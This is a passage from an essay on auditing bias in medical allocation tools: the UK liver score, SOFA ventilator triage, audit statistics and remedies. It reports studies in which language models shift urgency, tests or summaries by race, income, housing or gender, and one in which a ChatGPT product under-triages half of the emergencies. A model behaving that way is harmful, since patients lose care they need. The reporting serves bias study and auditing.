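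Clinicians in Leeds and London defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed the fall in deaths. Another letter pointed out that MELD, the alternative the critics favoured, also has difficulties with cancer. One of the clinicians, Varuna Aluvihare, co-wrote the developers' paper, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The medical point could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts longer survival for the same patient when a tumour is added.

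The TBS has given some people under 45 priority, so the harshest claim against it was too strong. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had each received a liver through the TBS as the patient expected to benefit most. Another 285 people in that age group had received one by other routes.

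So a younger patient could reach the top. It is harder to tell from 133 transplants whether this was as easy as it should have been, because that depends on how many people of that age were waiting and how ill they were. NHSBT's monitoring report records 2,389 transplants from the main list in seven and a half years, or about 320 a year. If the three years covered by the 133 transplants were typical, people aged 17 to 39 received roughly one in seven.

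The other routes supplied about two-thirds of the transplants in this age group. Centres can give a liver from a donor whose heart has stopped to any of their patients, and these livers made up about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first ninety months. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins before middle age. Its response, *NLOS*, calls this route a lifeline for some patients. But NHSBT estimates in its policy that such livers are about twice as likely to fail, so a younger patient who gets one because the TBS ranks her too low is still at a disadvantage.

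Waiting times suggest that many did lose out. Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The gap later widened to more than 200 days, according to BBC figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. A longer wait is not unfair in itself if the people waiting are in less danger, but it can cause harm that a count of deaths leaves out. In the seven groups' joint statement, a patient who had a transplant at 39 describes spending more than three years on the list and being too ill by the second year to work or do anything but nap on the sofa.

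### The scheme in 2026

The fall in deaths looks less certain in NHSBT's latest monitoring report, from October 2025, than it did after two years. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or left the list because they had deteriorated within a year of joining. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Some years were much better than under the old system and others were no better, and the pandemic disrupted part of the period. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

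The report also finds that the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors have changed by more than chance would explain. The median age of adults joining the list was 55 before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since, so a change in who needs a transplant is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

An official review has recommended replacing much of the rule. The charity PSC Support describes the main proposals in its September 2025 response to a draft. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted input. A new score would rank patients by need, using quality of life and other clinical facts as well as UKELD. Patients and doctors would get a tool for calculating priority, and patients could appeal. The charity also complains that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had not taken effect.

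Ranking by need would abandon the goal of maximising benefit, but the five-year limit had already prevented the score from achieving it. Ranking by need would not settle the argument about age either. If a 65-year-old is likely to die sooner than a 30-year-old with the same blood tests, ignoring age will give the younger patient a better chance and may let more older patients die waiting.

In November 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still working out what the recommendations would do (*Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* paper on the implausible effect of cancer, and Mumford heads the agency's transplant statistics. The bulletin gave no date for a new scheme. At the start of 2026,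 patients were under the October 2025 policy, which still ranks them by TBS and includes their age.

### Ventilators and the sixth point

The liver score ranks patients to five decimal places, whereas crisis plans for intensive care sorted them into a few broad groups, usually by their total on SOFA, the organ-failure score. A widely copied plan from the University of Pittsburgh used four bands: below 6, 6 to 8, 9 to 11, and 12 or more. A lower band meant a better chance of survival and so a stronger claim to a ventilator. Under such a plan, a rise from 6 points to 8 doesn't change a patient's priority, but a rise from 5 to 6 lowers it and can mean the patient doesn't get a ventilator.

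An error in the score therefore does the most harm just above a cut-off. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested SOFA on 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 American hospitals. Of these patients, 27,644 identified as Black. SOFA predicted death in hospital fairly weakly, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for a more detailed score based on laboratory tests. Both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients.

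The researchers then simulated a common crisis plan and compared each patient's priority group with whether the patient actually died. The plan wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the highest-priority group. The simulation used patients who had received ordinary care, so the figure does not count people whom a hospital refused a ventilator. It still shows that a modest error in prediction can become a large error in priority when a rule uses cutoffs to sort patients into groups.

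Part of the problem was creatinine, which SOFA uses to measure kidney failure. A patient with 4 points from other organs is in the top band. If long-standing kidney disease keeps their creatinine at 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, SOFA adds 3 points, and the total of 7 moves them to the second band, even if their kidneys are no worse than a year ago. Kidney failure was more common among Black patients than White patients in the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied. When Ashana and colleagues left creatinine out, the racial gap in SOFA's errors shrank.

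Age may be another part of the explanation. SOFA does not include it, so younger patients will tend to survive more often than older patients with the same score. Black patients in American hospital studies are often younger than White patients, as they were in the 2023 oximeter study. A hospital that leaves age out of its crisis plan to protect older people might therefore unintentionally overstate Black patients' risk of death. Adding age would probably improve the predictions, but it would also give older patients of every race lower priority.

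## Running an audit

An audit is a planned test of whether a system treats groups with equal need differently, with results others can check. The auditor has to put the earlier checks in order, decide beforehand what would count as a problem, and include enough patients to detect it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) explains how an organisation can do this, drawing on work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. It defines a score as biased if people with the same score have different basic needs depending on their race or a similar trait. By this definition, a score should be calibrated for need, whatever its label.

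### The steps in order

A hospital needs a list of the scores it uses before it can audit any of them. Staff may not think of a familiar score as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest asking them open questions about how they make decisions. They also suggest searching the health records for fields whose names contain words such as "risk", "index" or "screen".

For each score, the auditor writes down the decision it informs and the purpose of that decision. This can take persistence. In one example, an analyst asks a team what its "risk engine" predicts, and the team replies that it predicts risk. She reads the maker's promotional material and finds that it predicts medical costs. She then asks what the team uses it for, and learns that the aim is to find patients whose health is likely to get worse.

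Writing the label next to the score's purpose can expose a mismatch before anyone analyzes the data. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to miss appointments, while its label counts every missed appointment, including those of patients who had no transport. A hospital may use a mobility score to decide who can go home, but a patient who can't afford help will manage less well at home than a richer patient with the same mobility.

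The auditor also needs the exact definition of the label and the full allocation rule, including thresholds, exceptions and the dates of any changes. Without the rule, she can't tell which patients the score affected. If a hospital bought the software, its maker may not share the training data, but she can still ask which groups the data included and in what proportions.

Next she chooses a measure of need that does not depend on the label. She should do this before seeing any results, or she may be tempted to pick the measure that gives the answer she wants. Obermeyer and colleagues chose such a measure for the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who is seen first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many tests and treatments the patient will use. One hospital worried that the forecast would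 partly reflect race and insurance. The researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that measure, the index was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

The auditor compares groups at equal scores. She divides patients into tenths or hundredths by score and plots each group's average need within each band, with a 95% interval around each point. If one group's line lies above another's, its members have to be sicker to get the same score. She then repeats the comparison with other measures of need, such as blood pressure or blood sugar, to see whether the pattern holds. She also checks for a gap at the enrolment threshold, for example among the top 2% if the programme enrols those patients,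 because a gap far below the threshold may not affect anyone's place.

The most important comparison depends on the harm a mistake would do. In triage, an emergency team can quickly assess a patient and decide that she can wait, so Obermeyer and colleagues worried most about the miss rate. Care programmes have few places with a nurse, and giving one to someone who does not need it takes it from someone who does, so there they worried most about calibration.

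### Who does the work and when

*Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more detailed framework, with 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for one a hospital is building. The procedures cover eight decision points, from studying the problem to updating or retiring the tool.

| | Obermeyer and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
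|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of every score in the organisation | One tool that a hospital may adopt |
| Who leads | A senior executive, with a diverse committee | A project manager and a clinician, with other roles named for each procedure |
| When they test for bias | After listing the scores, starting with the riskiest | Before adoption, on past data and then on live data |
| What patients do | Sit on the committee | Describe existing inequities and help to shape how staff will use the tool |
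| What happens later | New audits on a schedule, or when data or settings change | Continuous monitoring against goals set before adoption |

A hospital with dozens of old scores would do better to start with the shorter guide, because it shows which ones to examine first. HEAAL is more useful when a hospital is considering a new tool and can still reject it. It includes a "silent trial", in which the tool makes predictions about current patients but staff don't act on the predictions.

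The extra detail takes a lot of work. Data scientists at Duke tried an early version of HEAAL on a model that predicts sepsis in children and ended up repeating the same analyses. After a reorganisation, the project manager found the work substantial but manageable. Kim and colleagues accept that hospitals cannot apply all of HEAAL to every tool without significant support. They also want each hospital to repeat the assessment, because the same tool may reduce inequality in one place and increase it in another. So far they have developed and tested HEAAL only with tools that hospitals built themselves, but most hospitals buy theirs.

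HEAAL separates the fairness of a model from the effect of using it. In one published case, a clinic considered using predictions of missed appointments to double-book the patients most likely to miss them, which would have worsened health inequalities. Conversely, a model may look unfair on paper even though following up its predictions would find patients whom doctors had missed. This can happen when doctors underdiagnose an illness, such as kidney disease, in one group. A good model will flag people in that group who have the disease but no diagnosis, and a test on past records will count them as false alarms.

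Kim and colleagues worry that hospitals could use their framework as a "rubber stamp", choosing whichever patients or results make a tool look harmless. They propose public registries like those for clinical trials. Even without a registry, an auditor can publish her plan before the analysis, stating the purpose, label, allocation rule, measure of need, groups and size of gap that would matter. Afterwards she should publish every planned comparison and the number of people in each group. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether she found no gap because there was none or because she had too few patients to detect one.

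### How many patients are enough

Imagine a nurse programme that selected 300 patients, 36 of them Black. The Black patients have an average of 1.0 more chronic conditions than the other 264. The standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another, is 2.5 conditions. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the gap, is

2.5 × √(1/36 + 1/264) = 0.44

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.1 to 1.9. It excludes zero, so the auditor reports a statistically significant difference.

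A smaller hospital runs the same programme and selects 90 patients, 11 of them Black. The gap is again 1.0 and the standard deviation is again 2.5, but the standard error rises to 0.80 and the interval widens to about −0.6 to 2.6. These data fit a gap of 2.0 conditions exactly as well as they fit no gap, so they don't show that the score treats everyone alike. Readers may still conclude that it does if the auditor reports, truthfully, "no significant difference".

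| | Larger programme | Smaller programme |
|---|---|---|
| Patients selected | 300 | 90 |
| Black patients selected | 36 | 11 |
| Observed gap in conditions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% interval | 0.1 to 1.9 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| Chance of detecting a true gap of 1.0 | about 61% | about 24% |

Even an audit of the larger programme would miss a true gap of one condition about four times in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 460 selected patients, 56 of them Black. Adding only White patients barely helps, because with 11 Black patients and thousands of others, the interval would still extend about 1.5 conditions either side of the estimated gap. A small hospital can combine several years of data or join with other hospitals if the same score and rule applied throughout.

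To show that a score is fair, an auditor should state the largest gap she would tolerate and declare the score acceptable only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A non-significant result isn't enough. Suppose the limit is half a condition and the larger programme's observed gap is 0.1, with an interval from about −0.8 to 1.0. The auditor can't rule out a gap twice as large as the limit.

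### Missing race data and overlapping groups

Some organisations have no record of their patients' race, sometimes because they chose not to collect it. Obermeyer and colleagues advise them to reverse that choice if they can. Otherwise, an analyst can estimate race from a patient's surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In simplified form, it calculates

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

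where ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of everyone else. The two products are 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 57% chance of being Black.

These estimates suit comparisons between groups better than decisions about individuals, and mistakes tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose 80% of the people the analyst classes as Black are Black, as are 5% of the people she classes as something else. If the misclassified people are typical of their true group, a real gap of 1.0 condition will look like 0.75 (80% minus 5%). With about 36 people classed as Black out of 300, the interval would then include zero. The mistakes also may not be random. A Black patient in a mostly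 White neighbourhood is easy to misclassify, and may have better access to care than other Black patients.

An audit that compares races and sexes separately can also miss bias against groups defined by both. Suppose the Black women and White men whom a programme selects have an average of four conditions, while the Black men and White women it selects have an average of three. If these four groups are the same size, the average is 3.5 conditions for both races and both sexes. The audit will find no difference, although Black women and White men have to be sicker to be selected.

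Checking every combination of traits soon leaves too few patients in each group. If 20 of the 36 Black patients in the larger programme are women, the confidence interval for the gap between Black women and the 264 other patients extends 1.1 conditions either side, so a gap of 1.0 is no longer significant. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons should also expect about one false alarm even if the score is fair. The best protection is to choose a few combinations in advance, after asking patients and staff who they think the system fails.

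### Gaps that arise without bias

The nurse programme's gap of 1.0 might not be bias, because it compares averages for everyone above the threshold. Suppose a score gives each patient's exact number of conditions, and a programme selects everyone with six or more. In group A, 90 selected patients have six conditions and 10 have ten, an average of 6.4. In group B, 50 have six and 50 have ten, an average of 8.0. Everyone faces the same threshold and patients with the same score are equally ill, so the averages differ only because group B has more very sick people. The auditor should therefore compare patients with nearly equal scores before she calls such a gap bias. This comparison usually requires more patients.

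Miss rates have the same weakness, as the section on calibration showed. Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the usual comparison with one that weights patients so that the groups have a similar mix of characteristics. In the earlier example, the score missed 20% of the people in need in group A and 40% in group B, but group A had 400 "high" patients per thousand and group B only 200. If the auditor counts each "high" patient in group B twice and each "low" patient as three-quarters of a person, group B has the same mix as group A. Group B then has 300 people in need, of whom the programme selects 240 and misses 60, so its miss rate also falls to 20%.

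This shows that the gap came from the different mix of "high" and "low" patients, but not why the mix differed. Incomplete records, like the missing blood test in the earlier example, could also have caused that difference. Pfohl and colleagues therefore want auditors to state their assumptions about what caused the differences between groups. They also assume that care is not limited to a fixed number of places, so their analysis doesn't establish how to rank patients fairly when care is scarce.

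An audit also needs similar assumptions about how people entered the data. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible predictions for each group remain correct for people outside the records if being recorded depended only on group membership or on the model's inputs. For example, a clinic may see too many older people, but a model that uses age can still predict correctly at each age. If being recorded depended on the outcome, because people came only once they were ill, the predictions can be wrong for people outside the records.

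New measurements can fill some of these gaps. One of Obermeyer and colleagues' partners wanted to help diabetic patients, but many people had no recorded blood sugar test. The partner trained a model on people with test results, used it to estimate the risk of those without, and planned to post home testing kits to the untested people at highest risk. In early results, this high-risk group was disproportionately made up of patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

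When groups compete for the same places, the auditor should also check how the score ranks them against each other. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, discuss a version of the AUC that does this:

P(score of person in need in group A > score of person not in need in group B)

In the two-group example, a person in need from group A outranks a person without need from group B 85% of the time, counting ties as half, but a person in need from group B outranks a person without need from group A only 69% of the time. The ordinary AUCs within each group are closer, at 0.79 for group A and 0.75 for group B. Wang and colleagues extend the cross-group measure to predictions of when an event will happen, including for patients whom researchers lose track of before the event. I would use it to find groups that lose out in the ranking, but not as proof of bias, because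 the two cross-group figures differ in this example even though the score is calibrated for need.

Auditors often begin by checking whether a group is well represented in the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggests that this check deserves less attention than it gets. In experiments on seven datasets, two of them medical, researchers removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, or altered how easily a model could infer group membership from the other inputs. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than people usually assume. Wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership could do far more harm.

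The same researchers propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that would accompany a dataset and help users spot each kind of damage. One measurement comes from training a model to predict each person's group from the other inputs and reporting its AUC. If the AUC is close to 1, removing the group from the data does almost nothing to hide it. The researchers call the profile a proof of concept. It is easy to produce because it needs no outside information. But it can only show a hospital that its labels look risky, not that particular patients are ill, so I wouldn't let it replace an independent measure of need such as a blood test.

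### Testing from the outside

Researchers, journalists and patients often have no access to the records or the model, but they may be able to submit cases and examine the results. A public calculator makes this easy, as it did for the patient who discovered how the British liver score treats age. If the formula is published, they can also run thousands of simulated patients through it, including combinations of characteristics too rare to study in real records. The result for each simulated patient can be exact, but averages depend on how realistic the whole set is. If the set includes many patients that no hospital would ever see, a rare fault can look common.

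The simplest outside test uses paired cases. The auditor writes two records that are identical except for one trait, such as race, and submits both:

effect of the trait = result with trait A − result with trait B

If two records differ only in one trait, and the system always gives the same output for the same record, the trait must have caused any difference between their outputs. If the outputs vary at random, as those of language models often do, the auditor has to submit each record many times.

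Paired cases can miss severe bias. The commercial cost score would have passed a paired test because race was not an input and both cases in each pair would have had the same spending. Such a test shows only whether a system responds to a trait. Checking whether it selects equally sick people from each group requires comparing need at equal scores, and a system can pass either test while failing the other.

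### Language models that set priorities

Paired cases are especially useful for auditing large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A hospital can ask one how urgent a patient's case is and get an answer that isn't based on a risk score or a chosen label. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, in which researchers ask models about written cases and no patient's care depends on the answers.

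In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used one model to generate 500 emergency cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. The researchers then gave each case to nine other models in 24 versions. One version gave no social background, and the other 23 added a detail such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The researchers asked each model four questions about each version, which produced 432,000 answers.

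Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, of about 3%. One rated Black and Native American patients as more urgent than patients with no stated background, and the other did the same for homeless patients. Recommendations for a mental-health assessment changed much more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 73% more likely to recommend one if the patient was homeless and 41% more likely if the patient was a transgender man. One model's score for recommending further tests rose by 7.4% for rich patients.

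The team published a larger version in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. Accounts conflict on what another result compared. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups than for other groups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* says they did so six to seven times more often than was "clinically indicated". Only the second comparison requires doctors to judge who needed an assessment, so readers could draw quite different conclusions from the two accounts.

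It is also hard to say which of these differences would hurt patients. A higher urgency rating usually helps the person who gets it and makes others wait. A mental-health assessment might help a homeless patient, or it might distract doctors from a physical illness. Homelessness can be medically relevant, for example when a doctor decides whether someone can recover at home. An extra scan for a rich patient is harder to justify, since income does not change what is wrong with the patient. But an unnecessary scan does not benefit the patient.

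Human triage is itself flawed. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) misclassified about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than White women to get too low a priority. A hospital should therefore compare a language model's triage decisions with those of its own nurses as well as with those of a perfect system.

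Later studies have compared more models on more realistic cases. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) turned records of 9,327 real emergency visits into 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's gender. Each replacement name came from the patient's own racial group, so that changing the gender would not also change the apparent race. The study tested five models with four kinds of instructions and collected 374,275 answers.

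The researchers found that changing only a patient's gender could consistently shift a model's ratings in one direction, even when the ratings were calibrated against hospital admissions within each gender. Both results can hold because the paired cases differ only in gender, while the calibration check uses real men and women, who come in with different illnesses. The check could also miss bias if doctors admit too few women, because admission is only a proxy for need.

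Buying a larger or more specialised model does not reliably reduce bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used cases of sick children to test ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. It changed social details in the cases and counted how often the urgency rating moved up, down, or by more than one level. The models differed substantially, but neither size nor medical training consistently made them less sensitive to these details. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes similar variation among three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication.

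An outside test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise people how urgently they should seek care, gave a different result. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study, published that February, the product's first independent safety evaluation. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the product gave too low a priority to 52% of the emergencies, including a dangerous complication of diabetes. The patient's race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. But the odds of less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold when the case included someone playing down the symptoms.

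This test used a deployed system but simulated patients. The researchers wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, so they could easily have missed a small effect of race or gender. An audit should also measure how often the product is wrong overall, because missing half of the emergencies is dangerous even if the product misses them equally often in every group.

### Language models that summarise care

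A model can affect who gets care without recommending anything. Social workers who decide how much help an older person needs may read a model's summary instead of the full notes, in which case they can't respond to a problem that the summary leaves out.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with descriptions of 617 older people, written by social workers in a London borough. Rickman made a male and a female version of each, excluding texts that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

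Llama 3, a model from Meta, showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma, from Google, did. Its summaries of men contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health, although the original texts used those words equally for both sexes. Some particular words differed far more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 18 | 1 |
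| Unable | 373 | 276 |
| Complex | 167 | 105 |

In one pair, Gemma's summary of the man listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while its summary of the woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found just 18 cases in which any of the four models had invented a diagnosis, so most of the difference came from omitting women's problems rather than inventing men's.

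Rickman also tested the tools used to detect bias. One program for measuring how positive a text sounds gave different results for the male and female versions of the same original text, so Rickman dropped it. An auditor who skipped this check could have blamed the summarising model for the measuring program's bias.

Rickman worked from real notes but simulated how the summaries would be used, and so did not observe whether any social worker offered a woman less help because of one. A home visit could also correct a misleading summary. Llama 3 had prepared the paired texts, which might have made them easier for it to summarise, but this would not explain why Gemma treated the two versions differently. Both models date from 2024, so a hospital would need to repeat the test on the version it uses now.

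### Testing the model as staff will use it

Even the same version of a model can behave differently depending on how a hospital sets it up. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between two imaginary patients who would each gain about 20 years of healthy life if treatment worked. In the main comparison, the treatment had an 85% chance of working for one patient and 82.5% for the other. The researchers then added one sentence of social information, for example about the patients' income, and asked again, sometimes letting the model see its earlier answer and sometimes starting afresh.

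Researchers tested eight traits in each of the four models, comparing how far new information moved the model's preference when it could see its earlier answer and when it could not. The difference was significant in 16 of the 32 comparisons, and chance alone would produce only one or two. In 11 of the 16, the model moved further towards the patient with the lower chance of success when it could see its earlier answer. In the other five, it moved further when it could not. An auditor who tests only single questions could therefore misjudge a system that holds long conversations.

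Having a second model review the first one's decisions may not reduce bias. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated patients competing for beds, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of 2,304 pairs, the patients were equally ill and differed in one trait, such as nationality or religion. A single model that checked its own work treated 6.9% of its pairs unequally, and a team of nine agents, including two separate auditors, did so for 6.1%. The difference was not significant.

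The separate auditors flagged many more problems than the model that reviewed itself, but they still missed 30% of the team's biased outcomes. They saw all of the biased cases when there was no limit on reviews, but only 66% when they could review just one decision at a time. They judged the cases they saw about equally well either way. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised the share they saw to 92%. These figures come from only 70 biased pairs from one model, so the percentages could change a lot in a larger test. A hospital that relies on this kind of review should record how many decisions the reviewer examined as well as how many it flagged.

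## Choosing a remedy

An audit can show that a score treats equally ill groups differently, but a hospital can't tell from the size of the difference how to correct it. Lowering the threshold for one group leaves a bad label in place, and a new label drawn from incomplete records will have the same gaps as the old one.

| What the audit found | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
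| The label understates one group's illness | New label | New data, and weaker prediction of the old label | Patients with equal scores still differ in directly measured illness |
| Records or instruments miss illness in one group | Better measurement | Tests, staff time and delay | Random testing still finds more undiagnosed illness in that group |
| An input follows the proxy but not the need | Different inputs | Possibly worse predictions for some patients | Predictions of directly measured illness get worse |
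| The score understates one group's risk and nobody can retrain it soon | Separate thresholds | Different treatment for people with the same score | People at the groups' thresholds differ in true risk |
| The predictions are sound but a time limit or cut-off works against one group | New allocation rule | Some patients lose priority | The group's access or health doesn't improve |
| Staff know important facts that the score leaves out | More clinical discretion | Staff time, and the staff's own biases | Overrides don't move places to sicker patients |
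| A simpler method does as well or better | Withdrawal | The simpler method's own errors | The programme reaches fewer people in need |

A hospital that finds several faults should usually correct the label first, because developers use the label to test every other change. Relabelling can be cheap. In the maker's test of the commercial cost score, it cut the excess illness by 84% and needed no new inputs. Better measurement costs more, since somebody has to test people who haven't come to a clinic. Doctors' discretion did little to correct the cost score, so a hospital that relies on discretion should record every override and compare the patients whom staff add with those they remove.

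### Separate thresholds for lung scans

A hospital can try to close a gap by changing the threshold, which doesn't require retraining the model. Coots and colleagues show the effect in lung-cancer screening. In data from the National Lung Screening Trial, 74% of Black people had an estimated risk above the 2% threshold, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. To scan 62% of every group, a programme would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people.

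Benefits and costs are meant to balance at the 2% threshold, so if the total cost of a scan, including its harms, is c, then finding a cancer must be worth c/0.02, or 50c. For a person with risk r, the expected gain from a scan is

50c × r − c

A Black person with a 2.5% risk would lose a scan with an expected gain of 0.25c. A Hispanic person with a 1.3% risk would get a scan with an expected loss of 0.35c. Nobody whose advice changed would lose more than about 0.4c, but nobody would gain by this measure, so the programme would achieve equal rates by causing small losses in three of the four groups.

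Part of the harm comes from requiring exactly equal rates. Coots and colleagues discuss another proposal that requires only that minority groups be scanned at least as often as White people. Black people's threshold could then stay at 2%, and the remaining harm would be the extra scans for low-risk Asian and Hispanic people.

### When the argument against them weakens

This reasoning assumes that an estimate of 2% means a 2% risk in every group. Suppose that one group's true risk is 1.67 times its estimated risk, because doctors have missed many of its past cancers. A person with an estimate of 1.2% then has a true risk of 2%, and the correct threshold for that group is

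2% / 1.67 = 1.2%

The separate threshold that seemed wasteful is now a reasonable stopgap if the developer won't retrain the model, although correcting the estimates would be better. The hospital would need evidence of the missed cancers to justify using the threshold.

Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans live shorter lives on average, and researchers attribute this to social conditions such as low income. A model may therefore predict a smaller gain for a Black person than for a White person with the same risk of cancer. Coots and colleagues warn that such a model could predict social disadvantage instead of the benefit of the scan.

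The argument also weakens when places are limited, because people just below the threshold may then lose a lot. Moving a place from one group to another means that one person gains it and another loses it.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with free rides to court, which can help people avoid arrest for missing a hearing. They simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White people due in court, a budget of $10,000 and a cost of $5 per mile. Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Maximizing appearances produced 730 extra appearances and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving Black residents half of the rides produced 710 extra appearances.

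The more equal division therefore resulted in 20 fewer appearances, a loss of just under 3% of the total. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not think either choice is the only correct one. A programme that sends nurses to patients' homes could face the same choice if one group lives farther away, and its managers could calculate how much each division would reduce the total benefit before they argue about which is fair.

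### Why more data can make a model worse

Collecting more records helps when a model was trained on too few people from one group and their labels are accurate, but it can do harm when the labels are biased. Suppose two groups are the same size and 30% of the people in each are ill. If doctors diagnose every case in group A but only a third of the cases in group B, the diagnosis rates will be 30% and 10%.

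A model trained on a handful of patients can't tell the groups apart and gives everyone a risk of 20%, which is 10 points too low for both. With thousands of patients, and inputs that reveal each patient's group, it learns to predict 30% for group A and 10% for group B. The error for group B has doubled to 20 points, but a test against diagnoses would show no error for either group.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, found this pattern in experiments outside health care. One used American census data from 1994, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned more than $50,000. The researchers treated income as a biased label for what people deserved to earn, and simulated a fairer label by changing enough women's labels to make the two rates equal.

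The researchers then trained a model on the original income labels, starting with ten people and adding up to 200 more, using a method that chooses new examples partly to reduce unfairness. The model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against recorded income, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But it was less accurate for women when measured against the fairer label, and that gap widened. Some methods add data from whichever group the model appears to serve worst, which here would have been men if accuracy were measured against recorded income.

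The same thing happened with a set of 1,471 Twitter posts labelled as offensive or acceptable. With more data, the model appeared to become fairer to posts in African American English when it was actually becoming less fair. Li and colleagues deliberately created a worst case by giving each post the label of its most biased available reviewer. Neither experiment shows how often more data would harm a medical model, but a health plan with doubtful labels should probably check them on a small sample of members before it buys more claims records.

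### Building fairness into the allocation

Developers usually train a model to predict as accurately as possible, and someone else then decides how to allocate the care. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* that correcting only one of these steps can fail. If a model underestimates how much care helps a disadvantaged group, a rule that equalises the two groups' predicted benefits will give that group more care than its true benefits justify. If the developer makes the predictions fairer but the rule maximises total benefit, most of the care may go to the other group because more of its members stand to gain a lot.

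Wang and Chen use a family of rules with an adjustable setting, α. If u is the benefit each patient receives, the rule divides the care so as to maximise

the sum of u^(1 − α)/(1 − α) over all patients

or the sum of log u when α is 1. A higher α gives more weight to the patients who benefit least. Suppose a nurse has 12 hours to divide between two patients. Each hour brings the first patient four units of benefit and the second patient one.

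| α | Hours for each patient | Benefit to each patient | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 and 0 | 48 and 0 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 24 and 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 16 and 8 | 24 |
| Infinite | 2.4 and 9.6 | 9.6 and 9.6 | 19.2 |

No calculation can determine which row is right, but a programme that chooses α has to state how much total benefit it will give up for a more equal result.

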